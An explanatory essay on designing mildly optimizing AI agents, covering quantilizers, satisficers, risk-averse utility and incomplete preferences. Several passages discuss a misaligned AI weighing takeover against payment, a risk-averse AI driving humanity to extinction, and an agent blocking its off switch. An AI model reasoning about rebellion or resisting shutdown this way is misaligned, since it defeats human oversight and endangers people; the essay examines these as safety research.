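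Most of the objectives in the table are still expected utilities, with the utility applied to the final total. Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that any objective that meets both the first condition and the extra one for endless tasks must be an expected utility. Among the objectives the method can handle, the only one that is not an expected utility is "no chance of a negative total", which resembles Simon's requirement that every possible outcome be satisfactory.

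The stock therefore makes more goals possible without making them milder. An agent that tries to get as close as possible to having three apples stops at three because a fourth would make its result worse. The same method can produce an agent that maximizes the average of its best 10% of results. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest this goal for searches such as finding faster algorithms, where one excellent result is valuable and poor ones do no harm.

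### Tests of the running total

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a neural network agent on this principle and tested it in four-by-four grids. In one grid, the agent could collect rewards of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. They asked the same trained agent for totals between −8 and 7 by changing only the starting stock. Its results, averaged over 30 training runs, were within 0.15 of every target. In another grid, each step of delay halved the value of a reward, and the agent hit small targets by waiting before collecting anything.

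They also used the video game Pong, where the usual goal is to win by as much as possible. When asked for score differences from −4 to 2 in 25-second games, the agent came within 0.23 of the target on average, letting its opponent score when the target was negative. When asked for 4, it averaged only 2.26, probably because its training data included too few games with such high scores. It also needed extra training data, which the researchers made by rewriting the stock in recorded games.

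Another experiment has a clearer lesson for mild optimization. The agent had to finish quickly while collecting at least a required amount. It received a penalty for any shortfall but none for excess. The table shows the average amount it collected under each of two penalties.

| Required minimum | Shortfall weight of 50 | Shortfall weight of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.38 |
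| 2 | 2.47 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 3.62 | 5.83 |

The heavier penalty should have made little difference to an ideal agent, because both penalties were large enough to make meeting the minimum worthwhile. Ávila Pires and colleagues think the real agent slightly misjudged its future rewards, and the heavier penalty magnified those errors. The agent then took more than it needed and spent longer on the task. An agent with only a lower limit may therefore build a large safety margin even when extra reward is worth nothing to it.

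The stock also has a practical drawback. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) states that agents that track past rewards still need a reward signal after training. An ordinary trained agent can act without one, but an agent told to collect three apples has to keep counting. If it fails to count some, it will take too many.

### Risk aversion inside expected utility

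An agent can also avoid risk while adding up outcomes in the usual way. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a risk-averse agent as one that disfavours bets with high variance. A concave utility function, meaning one with diminishing returns, produces this behaviour. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value resources worth w dollars at

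u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw).

The purpose is to make it possible to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and believes there is a 51% chance that people will honour a promise to pay it x dollars. Utility can never exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. With α = 0.01, cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would demand more than half the universe.

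The offer works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. If it gave itself a 60% chance of success and thought the promise had only a 51% chance of being kept, no payment would be large enough. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that risk-averse AIs would therefore rebel only once nobody could stop them, leaving no early warning. The reply was that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment would also provide a warning, and a less damaging one.

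Forethought prefers this function to rank-dependent utility partly because it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a sophisticated AI would have less reason to abandon it and the usual money pumps would not work. The function also keeps the AI equally cautious at every level of wealth. In early experiments with language models, risk aversion learned from small stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically large ones.

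But avoiding risk is different from limiting effort. Forethought argues that diminishing utility does not imply diminishing motivation, because the utilities describe only which gambles an agent prefers. Because people dislike effort, they often work less for an extra dollar when they are rich. Forethought suggests training AIs to work equally hard whether they have $10 or $1,000, so by its account a risk-averse AI need not be mild.

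A concave utility function can even make an agent try harder to be certain. Suppose an AI with α = 0.01 has $1,000 and a 1% risk of losing all of it. It would spend up to about $540 to remove the risk, while a risk-neutral AI would spend at most $10. Once the AI has almost as much utility as it can get, it has little left to gain except certainty of keeping it. This suggests the opposite of what another reader of the newsletter thought, which was that diminishing utility would stop an AI from using up the world's resources to make sure it had finished a task.

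More risk aversion isn't always safer. With α = 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394. If it cares about something besides money, it may also go to great lengths to avoid bad outcomes. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones gives up a near-certainty of any number of blue ones to avoid a one in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. Forethought warns that a risk-averse AI devoted only to human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out an even worse future. It therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization.

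Vamplew and colleagues make the same point about an agent with a single goal. Flattening its utility function doesn't stop it from maximizing, because more is still better. They suggest a utility that falls once the total passes a target ω:

u = −|ω − total|.

This is the apple agent's objective. Like a drive around a set point, it removes the reward for excess, but the agent still has a motive to make sure it hits the target.

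Designers could instead combine risk aversion with a milder choice rule, such as a quantilizer that ranks plans by expected concave utility. Risky plans would rank lower, and many would fall outside the top fraction. The quantilizer would still choose the five plans with the same probabilities as before, because a concave utility does not reorder plans whose scores are certain. Designers would also need a way to train a quantilizer, which Forethought considers an open problem.

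## Does every mild agent need a utility-like ranking?

The quantilizer at the end of the last section still ranks plans, using a risk-averse utility. Whether every mild agent has to do this depends on what "has a ranking" means. It could mean that an outsider can describe the agent's choices with a ranking, or that the designers have to build a ranking into the agent. Some ranking fits almost any behaviour, so describing an agent this way tells us little about how it works. What designers have to build in varies by design.

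### When a ranking has a utility function

As described in the first section, any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list corresponds to a set of ordinal utilities. In the 1950s, the economist Gerard Debreu extended this result to infinite sets of options, such as every possible combination of paint, labour and electricity. His theorem also requires the ranking to be continuous, meaning that if an agent prefers one option to another, it must still do so after a small enough change to either.

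Some sensible rankings fail this condition. Suppose a robot always prefers the plan with the lower risk of injury, and considers the score only when two plans are equally risky. It can compare any two plans, and its preferences never run in a circle, but no utility function represents them. At each level of risk, there would have to be a gap between the utilities of a plan scoring 0 and a plan scoring 1, and the gaps for different risk levels could not overlap. Every gap would contain at least one fraction, but there are more possible risk levels than fractions.

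This robot has a complete ranking of plans but no utility function, and it still takes the top plan. So the lack of a utility function doesn't show that an agent is mild.

### A utility function for any policy

The section on world states described a utility function that fits any behaviour by giving 1 to every history the agent might produce and 0 to the rest. An essay from May 2026, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, uses a similar function for a trading agent. The agent's utility is 1 when it does what a reference trader would do in the same situation, and 0 otherwise.

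Such a function is the agent's policy written in another form. You have to know what the agent does in every situation before you can write the function down, so you can't use it to predict anything new. By contrast, if you know that an agent maximizes the number of pink cars, you can predict that it will look for another way into a locked garage.

Designers can also benefit from this freedom. In the essay's example, the agent copies a profit-maximizing trader whenever that trader would act legally, and makes no trade otherwise. This agent maximizes expected utility and could be nearly as profitable as the original trader. Designers could build it by training the profit maximizer first and then training an imitator with the extra rule, which might roughly double the cost. The essay acknowledges that this doesn't help if the first agent is dangerous enough to do harm before anyone copies it.

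A utility function over histories fits a deterministic policy exactly, because any departure from the policy lowers expected utility. It fits a randomizing agent less well. If every history the agent might produce has a utility of 1, an agent that always produced the same one would do equally well, so the function doesn't explain why the agent randomizes.

### Rankings with a threshold

Standard utility theory assumes that an agent can detect any difference in utility, however small. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption. In a semiorder, the agent prefers one option to another only if the first option's utility is higher by more than some threshold.

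Suppose an agent choosing among the five plans notices only differences in score of more than 2. It has no preference between E and D (which score 10 and 8) or between D and C (8 and 7), but it prefers E to C, so its lack of preference is not transitive. If the agent accepts any plan that no other plan clearly beats, it accepts D and E. With a threshold of 5, it accepts B, C, D and E, the same plans as a satisficer that requires a score of at least 5.

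If a new plan that scores 20 becomes available, the satisficer still accepts B, but the agent with the semiorder now accepts only the new plan. That agent's standard rises with the best option available, as Simon expected people's aspirations to do.

A semiorder is a more informative description than a utility over histories, because some patterns of preference rule it out. Suppose an agent prefers w to x and y to z. Each difference in utility exceeds the threshold, so together they exceed twice the threshold. The differences between w and z and between y and x have the same total, so at least one of them exceeds the threshold, and the agent must also prefer w to z or y to x. An agent that prefers a plan only when it is at least as good on every goal and better on one can break this rule, in which case no single score with a fixed threshold can represent its preferences. With plans scored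 on two goals, it would prefer (2, 0) to (1, 0) and (0, 2) to (0, 1), but have no preference between any plan in the first pair and any plan in the second.

The economist Christopher Tyson derived satisficing from a similar limit on perception. In *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (2005), he assumed that decision makers have preferences but do not always perceive them. In a later version, *Cognitive Constraints, Contraction Consistency, and the Satisficing Criterion* (2007), the ability to perceive any given preference declines as the choice gets more complex. If adding options is what makes a choice more complex, this assumption is equivalent to giving up contraction consistency, the condition that an option chosen from a large menu must still be acceptable on any smaller menu that includes it.

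The five plans show how the condition can fail. Suppose a person notices only differences of more than 2 when comparing all five plans, but notices any difference when comparing just two. They would accept D or E from the full list, but only E when choosing between those two.

This explains how someone can have a complete ranking and still satisfice, but it offers little protection in an AI. The person accepts D only because they don't notice that E scores higher. The more accurately an AI compared plans, the fewer it would accept, until it accepted only E.

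*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2025) represents satisficing with a utility function that is close to 1 above a threshold and close to 0 below it. A computer-checked proof shows that the function identifies a single threshold as long as it always differs from those values by less than one half. The rule is equivalent to maximizing expected utility with such a function. It therefore resembles the satisficer that applies its threshold to outcomes, which still has a reason to make success more and more certain.

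### Why a quantilizer has no fixed utility over plans

With q = 0.5, a quantilizer picks B, C, D and E with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. An expected utility maximizer would randomize among these plans only if all four had the same utility. It would then be indifferent between this mixture and any other, including always picking E, whereas a quantilizer has to use these particular probabilities.

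Its choices also depend on which plans are available, including plans it never picks, such as plan A. If A is removed, the remaining base probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 1, which doubles them to 0.60 for B, 0.30 for C, 0.08 for D and 0.02 for E. The top half then contains all of E, D and C but only a sixth of B.

| Plan | All five plans | A removed, base rescaled | A removed, old limits kept |
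|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Net value | 3.48 | 1.96 | 3.48 |

The odds of B to C change from 2:1 to 1:3, and the chance of E doubles. Fixed utilities or weights for the plans could not produce these changes. A soft-optimal policy has fixed weights, since it multiplies each base probability by a function of the plan's score. With β = 0.5, its odds of B to C are about 0.74:1 whether or not A is available.

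The last column of the table shows that the change comes from rescaling the base distribution. If designers keep the original limit on each plan's probability, removing A has no effect. Deleting a harmless, low-scoring plan and rescaling makes the agent more selective even though q stays the same, which is a practical reason to fix the base distribution before deciding which plans to rule out.

A quantilizer does maximize something, but it is a function of the whole distribution p over plans:

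V(p) = Σ p(a) × s(a) if p(a) ≤ b(a)/q for every plan a, and −∞ otherwise.

This function ranks every possible distribution, so an outsider can describe a quantilizer with a complete and transitive ranking. But it is not an expected utility. Always picking B exceeds that plan's limit of 0.60, and always picking C, D or E exceeds theirs. The quantilizer's mixture of the four is allowed, so V ranks it above every plan it contains. An expected utility can't rank a mixture above all its parts, because the mixture's value is the weighted average of theirs. V therefore violates the independence axiom.

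Functions over distributions can be as uninformative as utilities over histories. For example, any policy minimizes the KL divergence from itself. V is more useful because it contains only the scores, the base distribution and q, and we can use it to predict what a quantilizer will do when any of them changes.

### What designers have to supply

The next table lists what some of the designs consult when they choose among plans.

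| Design | What it consults | What it picks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Base probabilities only | A draw from the base |
| Satisficer | A test that each plan passes or fails | Any plan that passes |
| Quantilizer | A complete ranking, without distances | A draw from the top fraction |
| Soft-optimal policy | A numerical score for every plan | A draw that favours high scores |
| Agent with an aspiration set | Expected totals for each metric, and a test for them | A mixture that passes |
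| Homeostatic agent | A numerical drive for every state | The plan with the lowest expected drive |

A pass-fail test for plans is technically a complete ranking with two levels, but it is much less dangerous than a full list of scores. Changing q from 0.5 to 0.01 makes a quantilizer pick E every time, without any new information. A satisficer that stored only "pass" or "fail" for each plan would be harder to turn into a maximizer of the score, because it would have no record of which passing plan scores highest. However, designers often create the test by applying a threshold to a score, and the agent may keep that score. Uncertainty can also turn a simple test into a finer ranking, as it did for the target regions in the section on world states.

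### Preferences with gaps

A design could also use a ranking that leaves some pairs of options uncompared. Robert Aumann published a utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that if preferences over lotteries meet the other axioms, they correspond to a set of utility functions. The agent considers one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* found that when probabilities are subjective too, dropping completeness leads to a convex set of expected utilities instead of a single one.

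Suppose the designers of the five-plan agent are unsure how much side effects matter, so they give it two utility functions. One is the proxy score. The other subtracts the hidden cost from that score, giving A to E values of 2, 5, 6, 6 and −90. Both functions rank B above A and C above B. D beats C on the first and ties with it on the second, so the agent prefers D to C. E ranks highest on the first and lowest on the second, which leaves a gap between E and every other plan.

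A gap is different from indifference. Thornley illustrates the difference in *There are no coherence theorems* with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between them would choose the egg if it came with an extra dollar, but someone with a gap might still have no preference. Similarly, raising E's score from 10 to 11 would not make the two-function agent prefer E to D.

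Behaviour can reveal gaps in a preference ranking, at least in principle. In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that some pairs cannot be compared. They show how certain patterns in aggregate choices can reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and apply their method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.

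For an agent with gaps, the usual rule is to accept an option unless another available option is better. The economist Amartya Sen argued that maximizing requires no more than this. Both D and E qualify for the two-function agent, so the gap allows it to avoid E but doesn't require it to. As with a satisficer, its safety depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans. *Confidence in preferences* proposes that more important decisions require more confidence in the preferences behind them, and that an agent defers a decision when its confidence is too low. An AI following this approach could ask a person to choose between D and E.

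Preference gaps may also help with shutdown. A useful painting robot should prefer a good paint job to a poor one, but designers may want it to have no preference between either job and being switched off. Complete preferences don't allow this. If the robot is indifferent between a poor job and being switched off, then by transitivity it prefers a good job to being switched off, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley makes this point in a comment on LessWrong. With a gap, the robot can prefer the good job to the poor one and still have no preference between either job and shutdown.

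### Can someone exploit the gaps?

The standard argument for completeness is a money pump. Suppose an agent owns the Fabergé egg and has a gap between the egg and the album. Someone offers to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the same egg with a scratch on it. If the gap is wide enough, the agent has no preference against either swap. If it accepts both, it ends up with a scratched egg when it could have kept a perfect one.

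John Wentworth once argued that agents with incomplete preferences were not necessarily exploitable. His example was an agent that will not trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell reversed this view, arguing that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, one that leaves the agent worse off in some way and better off in none.

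Thornley replies that the agent doesn't have to make both trades. It could follow a rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already given up. After trading the perfect egg for the album, it would then refuse to trade the album for the scratched egg. The rule doesn't make the agent act against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the scratched egg to the album.

This holds more generally if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades it will be offered and can predict its own later choices. The rule could cause a problem only if every remaining option were worse than something the agent had turned down. But an agent that foresaw this would not have made the earlier trade.

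Thornley also argues that each of the theorems people cite in favour of expected utility either assumes completeness from the start, doesn't concern preferences, or doesn't mention exploitation. The best-developed money-pump arguments for the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness too. If the argument for completeness fails, these arguments don't apply to agents with gaps in their preferences.

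Critics ask how following this rule differs from acquiring a preference. After the first trade, the agent reliably picks the album over the scratched egg, as if it preferred the album. Over many trades, the gaps might disappear from its behaviour, and designers who relied on them would lose the protection they provided.

Petersen addressed this worry in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a rule for choosing plans. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and picks any that was not previously worse than another of them. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty. If the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes, none of the gaps in its preferences close. If it discovers new outcomes, some gaps may close, but only up to a limit. Suppose an agent chooses among eggs and albums of varying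 quality, and can compare two eggs or two albums but never an egg with an album. It may have to reject a scratched egg in favour of an album, but its choice between the best egg and the best album stays open.

A commenter objected that this solves the problem only by definition. An agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it then behaves as if its preferences were complete. In the shutdown case, it might pick a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, and then stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen replied that, whichever plan the agent picks, the gap shows in which plans were acceptable at the start. The commenter's concern seems more important for mild optimization, because a gap between two plans does not limit how hard the agent works on the one it chooses.

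### Goals as selection rules

Designers can also describe a goal by the choices it leads to, without starting from a preference. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) represents a goal as a function that takes the whole decision problem, meaning the outcome of each available action, and returns the set of outcomes the agent considers good. A matching "selection function" returns actions instead. Taking the maximum is one of many such functions.

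| Rule | Choice among the five plans |
|---|---|
| Highest score | E |
| Second-highest score | D |
| Closest to the average score (6.4) | C |
| Within 2 points of an ideal plan, here B | B or C |
| Highest score among legal plans, if E is illegal | D |

The second-highest rule comes from an example about a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. No fixed utility function over the plans can produce this rule, because the agent picks D when C, D and E are available, but C when E is removed. The agent still needs a complete ranking to find the second-best plan, and it would pick E if someone added a plan with a score of 11.

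Aiming for the average is also sensitive to which plans are available, although it looks milder. If someone adds a plan with a score of 1,000, the average rises to 172 and the closest plan is E. The result also depends on whether the agent averages over distinct outcomes or over actions, two versions that Hedges and colleagues describe. If there were 20 slightly different ways to carry out plan A, each with a score of 2, the average over actions would be about 2.9 and the agent would pick A. As with a quantilizer, the safety of an agent with this rule depends on its list of options.

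Hedges and colleagues' version of satisficing uses an ideal plan. It needs a measure of distance but no ranking by score, and it excludes results that are too high as well as too low. However, designers have to supply the ideal plan, and an agent that already has it could carry it out.

Other rules ignore how good the outcomes are. One agent picks the beach with the most roads to it, in case of traffic. Another, a contest judge, wants only to vote for the winner, whoever that is. A modeller could give the judge a utility of 1 for voting with the winner and 0 otherwise, but would first have to work out which votes would match the result in that particular contest. Hedges and colleagues prefer to model that reasoning as part of the agent.

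The rule about legal plans raises a similar issue. Sen noted that one can model a person who refuses to break the law by giving illegal plans very low values, or by removing them from the menu before the person maximizes. Both methods can predict the same choices, but Sen called the first a "devised construction" that may not match anything the person wants. The two methods could also fail differently in an AI, because a large enough reward may outweigh the penalty if the agent's values merely make illegal plans unattractive. Hedges and colleagues describe such an agent, which considers illegal actions only when the reward exceeds some limit. With a limit of 9, it would pick E.

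Selection rules give designers more ways to write down a goal, but they don't identify which goals are safe. Many selection rules also have an equivalent utility function that takes the menu and the action taken as inputs. The main advantage of writing the selection rule directly is that designers can see what it depends on.

### The case that comparison is unavoidable

Suppose a seller has five firm offers for a house, each 20% higher than the one before, and only the price matters. If the lowest is $100,000, the fourth is $172,800 and the fifth is $207,360. *We Are Optimizers* asks what could justify taking the fourth. Its higher price is a reason to choose it over the third, but the same reason favors the fifth. If the seller prefers the fourth because the buyer is a friend, friendship is part of the comparison and the fourth may be the best offer overall. On this view, any reason for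 calling an option good enough already involves comparing it with the others.

The paper treats contentment in the same way. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan describes staying on the Italian Riviera when offered a trip to Rome, despite expecting to be happier in Rome. The paper assigns 10 units of enjoyment to each day on the Riviera and 12 to each day in Rome. With seven days left, staying is worth 70 units. Going to Rome uses up a day and subtracts 2 units for hassle, so it is also worth 70 (6 × 12 − 2), and staying is no worse than leaving. If the hassle subtracted only 1 unit, Rome would be better and staying would count as satisficing. So someone can easily find numbers that make a choice look optimal, whether or not Greenspan made any such calculation.

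Usefulness is a better argument for comparison. The imitator in the five-plan example compares nothing, and its net value is 2.74. Any agent that does better has to choose some plans more often than people do and others less often. Unless it improves by luck, it needs information about which plans are better. A satisficer gets this information by testing plans, and a quantilizer by ranking them.

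### The case for a weaker comparison

A mild agent's comparison of plans doesn't have to be complete or numerical. Agents with incomplete preferences can avoid being exploited, so the usual argument that capable agents must have complete preferences is weak. A quantilizer uses only the order of its plans, and the proof of its cost limit doesn't rely even on that order. Both quantilizers and satisficers can use a ranking without choosing the highest-ranked plan.

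A design can weaken all three at once. For example, the agent with two utility functions could accept any plan that both functions rate at least as high as B. The acceptable plans are then B, C and D. If the agent draws among them in proportion to their base probabilities, it picks B about 61% of the time, C 31% and D 8%. Its net value is about 5.4, compared with 3.48 for the best of the earlier quantilizers. The agent never has to compare D with E, uses only the order within each function, and doesn't look for the best plan.

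The result depends on the second utility function including the hidden harm that makes E a disaster. If both functions left it out, E would be acceptable and the agent would choose it about 2% of the time, like the quantilizer with q = 0.5. An incomplete ranking helps when designers can list several plausible versions of what they want and at least one accounts for the harm. Bales similarly suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that working out which goals an advanced AI is likely to have may sometimes matter more than finding a formal model of how it makes decisions.
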